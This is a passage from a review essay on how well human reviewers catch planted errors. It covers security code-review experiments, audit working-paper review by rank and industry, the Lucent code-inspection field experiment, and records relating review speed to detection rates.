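Reviewers often missed the injection through a lapse of attention that another look could fix. Those who missed the negative number were more like the auditor in the previous section who does not know the delivery rule. The warning came with a second reading, so the extra time might explain some of the improvement. But nobody who looked again reported the ordinary bug for the first time, which suggests that a second reading alone did little. It also suggests that people searching for one kind of error may not notice others.

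### Telling reviewers what to look for

Most reviewers appear not to think about security unless prompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when they described what they focus on in a review. A follow-up experiment tested whether an instruction at the start would change the result.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of Java that register users for a website. The code had two flaws. When a database error occurs, it writes sensitive information, including the user's password, to a log file. It also protects stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers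 were interested in security problems. The other two were told the same thing and given a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one with 7 items that all applied to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
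| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The article prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

Across the two flaws, a reviewer without instructions had a 12% chance of finding a given flaw, and a reviewer with any of the three sets of instructions had a 54% chance. The "eight times" in the article's summary is again a ratio of odds, and the chance itself was about four and a half times as high. The instructions were a few sentences long and had a much larger effect than any other intervention in these experiments.

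The only uninstructed reviewer who found the logging flaw works at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this problem. Others in that group said they had been thinking about the code's structure and readability, and three said that finding such flaws was not their job. One of them wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If everyone in an organisation assumes this, nobody reviews the code for security, even when several people approve each change.

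Even with the instruction, about half of the reviewers missed the logging flaw and about 40% missed the outdated algorithm. Many of those who missed the algorithm said they didn't know enough to recognise it, which may also be why the checklists added so little. An item about weak algorithms doesn't help a reviewer who thinks MD5 is strong, and one participant who had a checklist said, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review, but 32 of the 76 who received one said it had helped them.

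The evidence against checklists is weaker than the evidence for instructions. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the results are consistent with the short checklist raising detection of the outdated algorithm by more than 20 percentage points or lowering it by more than 10. In some of the earlier experiments that Braz and colleagues review, students with checklists found more defects, while other experiments showed no difference. Hatton's experiment with engineers had a null result, as this one did. It seems reasonable to conclude that a checklist can't replace knowing what its items mean, but not that checklists never help.

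Reviewers can still miss vulnerabilities even when they know their task is to find them. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven. Braz and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that manual security review is not very effective. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

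This last finding makes it harder to compare reviewers. A reviewer who reports everything that looks slightly odd will have a higher detection rate, but also more false alarms, than one who reports only defects they are sure of. Some of the differences between individuals may therefore reflect how willing they are to report doubtful cases, not how many defects they notice. Asking cautious reviewers to include doubtful cases could probably raise their detection rate, but it would also create more reports to sort through.

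Across these experiments, years of experience were generally a weak predictor of whether a reviewer found defects. Basili and Selby found a modest advantage for their most senior professionals. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, years of professional development had no significant effect, but how often participants reviewed code and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own predicted whether they found the vulnerability. A manager choosing a reviewer would therefore do better to ask about recent practice with the relevant kind of error than about seniority.

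### Small programs, volunteers and chosen defects

Random assignment makes the comparisons within these experiments fairly trustworthy. The groups with and without security instructions reviewed the same code in the same tool and did not differ significantly in experience, so the instructions almost certainly caused the improvement from 12% to 54%. The detection rates are much less certain, because they depend on the code and defects the researchers chose.

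Researchers have good reason to avoid defects that everyone or no one finds, since these can't show a difference between methods. Braz and colleagues ran pilot tests before both of their experiments, partly to check how often people found the flaws, and revised the code accordingly. Juristo and colleagues used only faults that a person applying any of the three methods correctly could detect. When defects are chosen this way, an average detection rate around 50% is not very surprising, and it would be a mistake to assume that human reviewers always find about half of the defects.

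The defects are also packed much more densely than in most code. Hatton's program had 26 faults in 62 lines, or about 420 per thousand lines. Basili and Selby's programs had about 40 per thousand, close to the 38 per thousand that Fagan's inspectors found in the Aetna program, which was new code that nobody had tested yet. Reviewers who find a fault every minute or two have a reason to keep looking, which they may lose after reading several clean changes in a row. None of these experiments measured how quickly attention fades.

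The programs were also short and self-contained. In ordinary work, a change of 150 lines may depend on thousands of lines that the reviewer can't see on the same page. Braz and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for larger changes. On the other hand, the participants did not know the code and could not ask its author about it.

Using volunteers biases the results in both directions. In the 2021 experiment, 472 people opened the first page, 194 went further and 146 produced usable reviews. In the 2022 experiment, 522 people opened the link and 150 remained at the end. Those who stayed were probably more interested in code review than those who left, which should raise the detection rate. But their only reward was a $5 donation to charity, and missing a flaw had no consequences for them. People reviewing software their own company is about to release have more at stake, though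 they also have deadlines.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about misunderstandings in delegated work is that Basili and Selby gave their code readers a specification and deliberately excluded faults in the requirements or the specification itself. In the bibliography program, for example, the specification says that words of more than three letters in a title are keywords, but the program also includes words of exactly three letters. A careful reader can find this fault by comparing the two. If the librarians had wanted three-letter words and whoever wrote the specification had misunderstood them, the same comparison would have led the reader to report a correct program as faulty.

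The unchecked negative number is closer to a misunderstanding, because reviewers had no written rule against employees buying a negative number of days. They had to infer what the company would want, and 14 of 66 did so without a warning.

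## Experiments in which auditors check work with known errors

Audit firms have several people check the same work before signing an opinion. In experiments, auditors doing this checking rarely found more than half of the errors researchers had planted, and did roughly as well as programmers. The rate varied a lot with the kind of error and with whether reviewers knew the client's industry.

### How audit firms check their own work

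A staff auditor, the most junior member of the team, carries out a test and records its aim, procedure, results and conclusion in a working paper. Someone more experienced then reviews the paper. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk of Type II Errors*, writes that the first reviewer is often a senior (the next rank up) or a manager, who reads in detail. Later reviewers, such as the partner in charge, probably read more generally. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, report that reviewing takes up more than half of an audit manager's time.

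Reviewers can ask for more work, but they see the client's books mainly through the preparer's file, so these experiments plant errors in audit files. Not all of these errors are misstatements. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work*, planted eight errors in a file on a fictional canoe company's investments. One was a missing signature, which does not affect the company's accounts. Another was a proposed correction with the debit and credit reversed. Entering it would have doubled the misstatement instead of removing it.

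*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises the earlier experiments, in which reviewers rarely found more than 50% of the planted errors even in highly simplified settings. They found less than 50% in a somewhat more realistic one. That comparison rests on few experiments with different errors, but it gives some reason to think that simplified experiments overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

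### Mechanical and conceptual errors

Researchers usually divide the planted errors into two types. Mechanical errors are wrong calculations, numbers miscopied from elsewhere in the file, and other mistakes that a reviewer can check for with little judgement. Conceptual errors arise when the preparer misapplies an audit procedure or misreads its results, and so fails to do further work that the results require.

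Robert Ramsay's 1994 experiment found that seniors were better than managers at detecting mechanical errors but worse at detecting conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, repeated the comparison one level down, with staff auditors and seniors reviewing a hypothetical set of working papers. The seniors identified mechanical errors less accurately than the staff auditors but conceptual errors more accurately.

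Harding and Trotman interpret this as a gradual shift towards more conceptual reviewing as auditors are promoted. Staff auditors may also be in better practice because they do most of the calculating and copying themselves. This would fit the security experiments with programmers, in which recent practice predicted detection better than years of experience did.

The difference between ranks is a reason to mix them. Harding and Trotman also paired auditors who had worked alone and pooled each pair's findings. Pairs of one staff auditor and one senior outperformed pairs of two seniors and pairs of two staff auditors.

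An invented example shows how large the advantage might be. Suppose a file contains equal numbers of mechanical and conceptual errors. A senior finds 30% of the mechanical errors and 60% of the conceptual ones, a staff auditor does the reverse, and reviewers miss errors of each type independently. Each auditor finds 45% of all errors. Two seniors together find 51% of the mechanical errors and 84% of the conceptual ones, or 67.5% overall. A senior and a staff auditor find 72% of each type. The mixed pair finds only 4.5 percentage points more errors overall than two seniors, but it costs less and finds many more of the mechanical errors.

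The two types resemble the slips and misunderstandings described earlier, but the match is imperfect. A preparer can misapply a procedure through carelessness, or make a "mechanical" error because nobody explained which number to copy. But one of the conceptual errors in Carrasco's file is close to a delegated misunderstanding. The audit program, the list of procedures for the preparer to carry out, called for the current market value of the investments. The preparer tested the purchase price of one of them, did not test its value at the end of the year, and signed off the step as done. A reviewer could not have caught this error by checking only the arithmetic. The reviewer had to compare the work with the instruction and know that a purchase price does not establish current value.

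### Auditors outside their own industry

Banks, hospitals and manufacturers keep their books differently, and large audit firms organise their staff by industry. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, tested seniors and managers both inside and outside their own industry. When they worked in their own industry, seniors found more mechanical errors and managers found more conceptual ones, so they complemented each other. This pattern did not hold when they worked outside their industry, where they were not effective at detecting errors.

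Gold and colleagues report that specialists in this experiment detected 75% of the errors common in their own industry, but also give the experiment as their example of detection rates below 50%. The two figures are compatible if reviewers did much worse in other conditions. The 75% covers only specialists looking for familiar errors, so it is a poor estimate of what a reviewer finds in general.

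In the 2002 experiment, Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams with nominal teams, which they formed afterwards by combining the results of a senior and a manager who had worked individually. Within their specialism, real teams found fewer mechanical errors than nominal teams but about as many conceptual ones. Outside it, real teams found fewer errors of both types.

So people reviewing as a team catch fewer errors than their separate reviews would catch combined, possibly because managers pay less attention to arithmetic they know a senior has already checked. Harding and Trotman also formed their mixed pairs by combining the results of people who had worked alone, so real pairs might not have done as well.

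Audit partners decide who reviews what, so they need to know which errors their subordinates can find. In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked partners to predict which types of planted error managers and seniors would detect, and compared the predictions with what the managers and seniors had found. The partners were substantially overconfident. Their predictions were more accurate for managers than for seniors, and for mechanical errors than for conceptual ones. They were no more accurate for frequent and important errors than for rare and minor ones.

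*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgements of errors in working papers, with no difference between the ranks or between types of error. A partner who accepts a reviewer's assurance that a file is clean may therefore be relying on an overconfident judgement.

### Narrower reviews and extra duties

Bamber and Ramsay tested advice once common in the professional literature, that reviewers should concentrate on the type of error they detect best, which may be mechanical errors for seniors and conceptual ones for managers. In their experiment, 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed a hypothetical set of working papers. Those who looked for only one type of error took longer on average than those who looked for everything, and had a higher error rate. Gold and colleagues also found that general reviews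 detected more errors than specialised ones.

Programmers found far more security flaws after researchers told them to look for security problems, which looks inconsistent with this result. But most of those programmers had not been thinking about security, so the instruction gave them something new to look for. The auditors already looked for both types of error, and their instruction was to ignore one. Deciding which type an error belongs to may also take some effort. A manager could reasonably remind reviewers of a risk they tend to forget, but not tell them to disregard the rest.

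Ballou found that even a routine extra duty can interfere with a review. Auditors from two international firms, all with specialised knowledge of financial services, reviewed a working paper about an unexpected change in a client's figures, for which the client had offered an innocent explanation. Ballou measured the reviewers' risk of accepting such an explanation when the real cause was a misstatement. He had some reviewers write review notes, the comments that tell a preparer what to fix, and gave some a decision aid to help them recall relevant knowledge.

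The decision aid reduced the risk, but the instruction to write notes increased it. When reviewers had both, the effects offset each other. Ballou's explanation is that reviewers who are busy writing up deficiencies have less attention left to consider what else could have caused the change. This is plausible but tentative, and the experiment measured reviewers' judgements, not the number of errors they found. Still, review notes are standard practice, and a file with many of them looks like evidence of a careful review.

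Reviewers who repeat more of the preparer's work do not always catch more errors. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) compared reviewers who knew the preparer with reviewers who did not. Those who did not know the preparer redid more of the work but caught no more of the wrong decisions about individual items. On a complex task, they also caught fewer wrong conclusions about the whole group of items. On a routine task, familiarity did not affect how many wrong conclusions reviewers caught.

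Knowing who prepared the work may help a reviewer guess where the reasoning is likely to go wrong, but it can also make the reviewer too trusting. In a 2001 experiment by Tan and Jamal, managers rated memos by outstanding seniors more favourably when they knew who had written them.

### Time pressure

Audit teams often have to meet a reporting deadline. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, found that auditors became less effective but more efficient as time pressure increased. Both can happen because efficiency depends on the time spent. Suppose a reviewer finds six of ten errors in three hours, but four when limited to an hour and a half. A firm that measures output per hour would see an improvement, from 2 errors found per hour to about 2.7, even though the number left in the file rises from four to six.

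Later studies by Choo (1995) and Glover (1997) suggested instead that auditors' judgement improves as pressure rises from low to moderate, perhaps because some pressure helps people concentrate. Bowrin and King (2010), in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, tried to resolve the conflict with a field experiment on 63 public accountants. Auditing was again less effective under greater time pressure, but the size of the effect differed between the two tasks. They advise firms to resist cutting the time for compliance tests, which check whether a company followed its own control procedures. They did not recruit firms or auditors at random, and they describe their measure of task complexity as imperfect.

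Halving the time therefore can't be said to lower the detection rate by a fixed amount. A moderate deadline might do no harm on a simple task but could matter a great deal on one that requires thought.

Time pressure can also change what auditors notice. Braun (2000) predicted that auditors short of time would concentrate on documenting how often misstatements occur and pay less attention to their nature, and the results of an experiment supported the prediction. For example, a hurried auditor might correctly count five sales recorded too early but miss a possible fraud by not noticing that the same salesperson made all five just before a bonus deadline.

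More time helps only if auditors spend it on something that could reveal the error. *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* (Luo, 2011) describes a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman in which auditors responded to a higher risk of fraud by putting more effort into the same procedures rather than choosing different ones. In the earlier sales example, spending extra hours on the orders would not reveal the error, because the evidence is in the delivery records.

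### Remote review and testing every transaction

Reviewers increasingly read files on a screen, away from the people who prepared them. *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, 2026) covers 79 papers published between 1999 and 2023, of which 35 were experiments and only seven dealt with the effects of technology. The evidence generally favours meeting in person. In a 2004 experiment by Brazel and colleagues, preparers who expected a face-to-face review made better judgements than those who expected an electronic one, but took longer. Agoglia and colleagues found in 2009 that electronic reviews often led to lower-quality judgements.

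These results concern the quality of auditors' judgements and do not show what share of planted errors a remote reviewer misses. Preparers who expect to answer questions in person take more care, so part of the benefit of a face-to-face review comes before it begins. Detection rates omit this part, because when preparers make fewer errors, the finished accounts improve even if reviewers catch the same share.

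Software that tests every transaction removes the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but Cameran and colleagues cite a warning that it may flag more unusual entries than auditors can handle. If it flags 0.5% of 2 million invoices, examining all 10,000 at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Examining only some of them would bring back the risk of an unrepresentative sample, and skimming them all would make errors easier to miss.

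A misunderstanding that affects every entry may not produce unusual entries. If a bookkeeper records all sales on the day of the order, no sale stands out. Software could catch the problem by comparing sales with deliveries, but whoever programmed the comparison would need to know the rule that the bookkeeper got wrong. Cameran and colleagues expect such tools to reduce mechanical errors and make detecting conceptual ones more important. Judging by the ranking experiments above, more of the work would then fall to more experienced reviewers.

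The order in which auditors see the evidence may matter too. A 2017 experiment by Rose and colleagues found that auditors had difficulty recognising patterns in visualisations of large data sets when they viewed these before the traditional audit evidence. The researchers recommended starting with the traditional evidence.

### A manager in the room

Participants in all these experiments knew that someone would examine their answers, which probably made them more careful. Carrasco measured a related effect, using accounting students with an average of about seven weeks of audit experience as stand-ins for new staff auditors. Some worked alone. Others shared a room with a woman playing an audit manager, who was busy with a different task, and they knew she would not review their work. Before the main review, each student had either prepared or reviewed a similar working paper for another fictional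 company.

| Earlier task | Errors found when alone (out of 8) | Errors found with a manager in the room (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed a similar paper | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Prepared a similar paper | 0.68 | 1.57 |

The 37 students who worked alone found an average of 0.76 errors, or about 10%, and the 30 with a manager in the room found 1.30, or 16%. Most of the difference came from students who had prepared a similar paper first, and from mechanical errors. This suggests that a manager's presence alone can raise the detection rate, at least among beginners. Experienced auditors may react less.

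Overall, the students found one error in eight, far below the usual figures for auditors, even though a request for more work or for advice from a superior counted as finding the error. But Carrasco chose investments because students had little experience of auditing them. The low rate is therefore better evidence of what happens when firms give reviews to people new to the subject than of how well auditors review in general.

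The students also found a smaller share of the five mechanical errors (about 10%) than of the three conceptual ones (about 17%), so mechanical errors aren't necessarily easier to find. This is consistent with the finding that junior auditors are relatively good at mechanical errors, because that finding compares people of different rank on the same errors.

Experimental files are also short and, like the programs in the previous section, probably contain far more errors than most real files, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. In practice, though, reviewers often know the client from earlier years and can question the preparer, which these experiments mostly prevented. The length of the files and the number of errors seem likely to matter more for catching routine errors, while knowing the client and questioning the preparer seem likely to matter more for catching conceptual ones.

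Finally, an auditor who reports an error at work may embarrass a colleague or reopen a file that everyone considers finished, whereas one in an experiment loses nothing by reporting it. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a scenario in which, after the detailed review, they discover an error that points to a material misstatement. The auditors were more willing to report their own error than a colleague's if the office blamed people for mistakes, but not if it treated mistakes as something to learn from. The office's attitude and who had made the error affected their willingness to report mechanical errors, but not conceptual ones.

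## A field experiment on how many people review and who they are

In the mid-1990s, a working software team at Lucent Technologies, a telephone-equipment maker formerly part of AT&T, let researchers randomly assign reviewers to each piece of its code. Two reviewers found about as many defects as four. Who reviewed the code seemed to matter more than how the company organised the review.

### How the experiment worked

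*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed six developers who were writing a compiler for use with Lucent's telephone switches. The compiler had about 65,000 lines, including 10,000 from a prototype that were not inspected. A typical release of Lucent's switch software needed about 1,500 inspections, and *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) estimates that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70.

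The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months. Harvey Siy, a doctoral student who had joined the team to run the experiment, drew an arrangement and a set of reviewers at random whenever a developer finished a unit of code, about 300 lines on average. The pool was the six developers and five colleagues from other projects. All had been at the company for at least five years, but few had much experience with the programming language, C++.

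Three things varied: the number of reviewers on a team (not counting the author of the code), the number of teams, and whether the author had to repair the first team's defects before a second team began. The inspections were divided as follows:

| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, repair in between | Two teams, no repair in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
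| 4 | 13 | not tried | not tried |

The process resembled Fagan's inspections, except that reviewers started searching for defects while reading alone, and a reviewer rather than the code's author paraphrased the code at the meeting. Afterwards, the code's author recorded what they had changed in response to each issue. Of the issues, 18% led to changes in how the program worked, 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% were false alarms. The results below count only the 18%.

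Porter and colleagues measured working hours, elapsed time and the number of defects found per thousand lines. Defect density normally can't stand in for a detection rate, because it also depends on how many defects the code contains. But they assigned code to the review arrangements at random, so each arrangement should have received code with about the same number of defects per thousand lines on average. If reviewers in one arrangement find 20% more defects per thousand lines, their detection rate is probably about 20% higher.

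Randomisation doesn't reveal the detection rates, and it works poorly for an arrangement with only four or five inspections. Porter and colleagues tried to estimate the total number of defects by the overlap method, but rejected it, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. They planned to track defects found later, in testing and use, which would take years.

### Two reviewers found about as many defects as four

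Single reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than teams of two or four, which did not differ significantly from each other. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two made no significant difference, nor did having two reviewers work separately. Effort rose with the total number of reviewers, so four reviewers spent significantly more working time than two.

The evidence against single reviewers comes from seven inspections. Reviewer F, one of the most influential people in the pool, happened to do none of them. But six of the seven took place early in the project, when inspections generally found more defects, and that should have made single reviewers look better.

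Having the author repair defects between two inspections was meant to free the second team to look for new ones, but it didn't help. Two-person teams at first seemed to do better with repair, but Porter and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared them with other inspections from the same period. Repair also caused delays. When two teams of two inspected the code with repair in between, the median time from the request to the last meeting was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta attribute the delay to scheduling the second inspection. The researchers had agreed to stop anything that endangered the project, and early in 1995 they dropped the two arrangements with repair and the one with a single reviewer.

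The median number of defects found fell from 18 per thousand lines in the first three months to 10 in the rest of the project. The developers could test later code more thoroughly before inspection, and they may have understood the task better. Porter and colleagues also suggest that the requirements for the early parts were easier to misinterpret. But reviewers could also have become worse at finding defects. We can't tell these explanations apart from defect density alone, because the code was not randomly assigned to early or late inspections.

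### Who reviewed, and what they reviewed

The number of defects found varied widely even among inspections with the same arrangement. To find out why, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, built a statistical model of all 88 inspections. The length of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, whether reviewer B took part and whether reviewer F took part together explained about half of the variation. Team size, number of teams and repair explained almost none of it, with Porter and Votta putting the share of these three factors at 3%.

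This comparison exaggerates how much the code and the people affect detection. A longer unit usually contains more defects, so reviewers will find more in it even if they are no better at detecting them. According to the model's published figures, length accounts for roughly 16% of the variation, the part of the compiler for 12% and the two reviewers for 18%. Only the last figure is a useful measure of reviewers' ability to detect defects. It may be somewhat too high, because the researchers selected these two from a pool of 11 after seeing the data. Still, each reviewer's effect was far too strong to be likely by chance.

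The reviewers also differed in what they reported. H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, but their colleagues dismissed most of those issues at the meeting. E and G mostly commented on style and readability, while F found almost as many real defects as style problems. All 11 had similar backgrounds and had received inspection training, so a manager could not easily have predicted these differences from their records. That fits the weak effect of experience found in the laboratory.

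The effect of the code's author on the number of defects found is harder to determine, because the developers specialised. One developer wrote 17 of the 19 units that handle the compiler's symbol table, its list of the names used in a program, and reviewers found the fewest defects in that part of the compiler. The developer may have been unusually careful, or the task may have been easy. The model includes the part of the compiler but not the author, because it can't separate their effects.

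Reviewers who spent longer preparing found slightly more defects, with a correlation of 0.26. But this doesn't show that more time would have helped, since finding defects itself adds to preparation time. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of the model for this reason.

### What meetings add and what they lose

When Lawrence Votta, one of the researchers, asked developers on the switch project what made inspections effective, 79% mentioned synergy, the idea that reviewers meeting as a group find defects they would miss alone. If the developers were right, many defects should first turn up at the meeting.

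Estimates of this share differ widely. Votta found that only about 5% of the defects in a set of design inspections at AT&T first came up at the meeting. Watts Humphrey, who wrote a well-known book on managing software development, put the figure at about 25%. In the Lucent experiment it was 30%.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, looked for an explanation in interviews and in notes from the Lucent meetings. High figures were associated with particular developers. Some reviewers searched for defects during preparation, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and left the search for the meeting. So a meeting can look productive because people prepared badly. In the inspections with usable notes, only 30% of the defects first found at a meeting came up during or right after a visible group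 discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others by reading the code a second time.

Later experiments tested this by replacing the meeting with more individual reading. Porter and Votta describe one in which 21 students and 27 professionals inspected written software requirements. Those who read alone twice found more defects than those who read once and then met. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared the two approaches with 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they were better at weeding out false alarms, and participants preferred them. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, describes a case study of 3,000 inspections at Lucent itself, where inspections without meetings were as effective as those with them.

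Meetings can also lose defects when a reviewer notices a problem alone but doesn't mention it, or when colleagues talk the reviewer out of it. In an experiment with 48 students, the defects lost this way cancelled out those the meetings gained. Two plausible reasons for the losses are fear of asking a stupid question and pressure to agree with the majority.

In the compiler project, meetings dropped an average of 26% of the issues on a reviewer's list. Most of the dropped issues were probably not real defects, since only 13% of the issues raised in preparation turned out to be. But the code's author no longer had to investigate an issue once a meeting had dropped it, so nobody knows how many of the dropped issues were real defects. Porter and colleagues assumed that few were.

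### Why four reviewers did not beat two

The second reviewer helped at Lucent, which is consistent with laboratory evidence such as Hatton's experiment, in which pairs found far more faults than individuals. The third and fourth reviewers did not help, which is puzzling because, by the formula for independent reviewers, four people who each find half of the defects should together find a quarter more than two.

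The records give little evidence that the extra reviewers found the same defects as the first two. In both two-person and four-person teams, the median share of defects that more than one reviewer had found in preparation was zero. However, reviewers found so few defects in each unit that a median of zero could hide some overlap. Two people who find one defect each will often have none in common, even if they are good at finding the same kinds.

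Reviewers also don't seem to have prepared less carefully when they knew that three others were reading the same code, since members of four-person teams found about as many defects per line in preparation as members of two-person teams.

Taken at face value, these two findings deepen the puzzle, because four equally productive reviewers with no overlap should bring twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have dismissed real defects, because they dropped a larger share of the issues raised. But to cancel the advantage, four-person meetings would have had to lose about half of the real defects, which seems too many for this to be the whole explanation.

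The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference. When planning it, the researchers ran simulations that suggested five inspections per arrangement could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. They assumed the code would contain 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, but reviewers in the experiment found a median of 12. Unless reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the defects, the code contained fewer than the researchers had assumed, which makes differences harder to detect.

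The experiment had 49 inspections with two reviewers in total and 32 with four. At 12 defects per thousand lines, two reviewers find 3.6 defects in an average unit. If four found a quarter more, or 4.5, an experiment of this size would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference, by a rough calculation that uses the variation the follow-up model left unexplained. The chance would be about nine in ten if four reviewers found 70% more, as they would with no overlap and no losses at the meeting. The results are therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the third and fourth reviewers, but they are compatible with the benefit that the formula predicts.

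An interim report with the same title, by Porter, Siy and colleagues, covered the first 34 inspections. In those, two teams of two seemed to find over a third more defects than one team of four, and single reviewers were not significantly worse than larger teams. Neither result held up once all 88 inspections were complete. The interim comparison included only four inspections by four-person teams, so the early results could easily have been due to chance.

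Two other studies in the 1995 review suggest that extra reviewers help less than the formula predicts. In one, an IBM researcher named Buck found no difference between teams of three, four and five people in 106 inspections of the same code. Each team included the code's author, so there were two to four reviewers, the same range as at Lucent. In the other, nine teams of three students each inspected a requirements document with 99 planted defects. The average team found 35% of them, and all nine together found 78%, in a total of 324 hours of work. If the teams had missed defects independently, together they would have found 98%.

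The third and fourth reviewers at Lucent probably found some additional defects, but fewer than they would have if reviewers found defects independently, and too few for the experiment to detect. They might have added more with different instructions, since all the reviewers had the same general task of finding defects, with no checklist or assigned focus.

In an experiment by Porter and Votta, 48 students and 21 professionals inspected requirements documents in teams of three. Some reviewers followed a procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions, while their teammates covered other classes. Reviewers who used these procedures found more defects than those who used a checklist or no aid, and they were no worse at finding defects outside their assigned class. The auditors in Bamber and Ramsay's experiment did worse when they concentrated on one type of error, but their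 instructions narrowed the search without giving them a better search method.

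## Company records on reading speed and volume

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how much material people reviewed. At work, reviewers choose how fast to read, and their employers decide how much to send them. In records from a training course and several large organisations, slower readers seem to find a larger share of the defects, although the gain is modest and uncertain. The records on volume are less useful for measuring detection, because companies count comments, approvals and reverts far more often than missed defects.

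### Developers reviewing their own programs

The strongest study of reading speed is Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), which uses data from the Personal Software Process course. Programmers write ten small programs and record how long each step takes and where they find each defect. From the seventh program on, they review their own design and code before compiling. Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Developers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines per hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. Speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability and for other steps in the process.

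Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, gives the comparison with faster reviews, using slightly different samples from the same course:

| Type of review | Share found, faster than 200 lines per hour | Share found, 200 or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code, programs in C | 42% | 52% |
| Code, programs in C++ | 44% | 53% |
| Design, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
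| Design, programs in C++ | 50% | 57% |

(The speed of a design review is measured in lines of the finished program. The last difference is not statistically significant.)

Paulk also estimated the effect of speed using regression models that control for program size, time spent writing the program and the developer's ability, judged by the defects in their first three programs. Each additional hour of code review per thousand lines raised the detection rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. Slowing down from 400 to 200 lines per hour adds 2.5 hours per thousand lines, so it should raise the detection rate by 5 to 10 points. Slowing down further to 100 lines per hour would take five more hours and add 10 to 20 points. The gains must level off eventually, but Paulk found no particular speed at which reviews became much better. The threshold of 200 lines per hour comes from older inspection guidelines.

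Review speed is a poor predictor of how well a single review goes. Paulk's models explain only 2% to 10% of the variation in detection rates. Many reviews found either none or all of the defects, which can easily happen when a small program contains only a few.

The developers also chose their own speed, so the relationship may arise partly because finding defects slows a review. Suppose a developer reads a 100-line program in 20 minutes, or 300 lines per hour. If the developer finds two defects and spends another ten minutes recording and correcting them, the pace drops to 200 lines per hour, and the review moves into the slower group because of the defects found. The same problem made preparation time hard to interpret in the Lucent experiment.

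Like other project histories, these records probably overstate the detection rate, especially since the developers themselves did most of the searching for remaining defects. The total may also include many typing errors that the compiler would have reported anyway. A developer who misread the assignment while writing the program would probably misread it again while reviewing it.

### Inspection records from larger projects

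Paulk also examined 162 code inspections from a project that maintains a high-reliability system. Inspections at the recommended pace of under 250 lines per hour found 61% of the defects, while faster ones found 72%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one hardly mattered. Teams may also have slowed down for difficult code, where defects are harder to find, which would make slow inspections look less effective than they are.

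McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, expresses the effect of speed as a formula, based on a project at the defence company Lockheed Martin:

detection rate = 1 − 0.00075 × R

R is the number of lines divided by the inspectors' total preparation hours. The formula gives a detection rate of 93% at 91 lines per hour and about 78% at 300 lines per hour. If four people prepare for the same inspection, 91 lines per hour of combined work means each person reads about 365 lines per hour, so McCann's speeds are not directly comparable with the 200 lines per hour for a developer working alone.

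The 16-point difference between the two speeds is at the low end of the 15 to 30 points that Paulk's estimates imply. The rates themselves are much higher than Paulk's, perhaps partly because several people took part. They are also shares of the defects eventually discovered, so they have the usual upward bias. The project's records are confidential, and McCann's article uses simulated data with the same characteristics.

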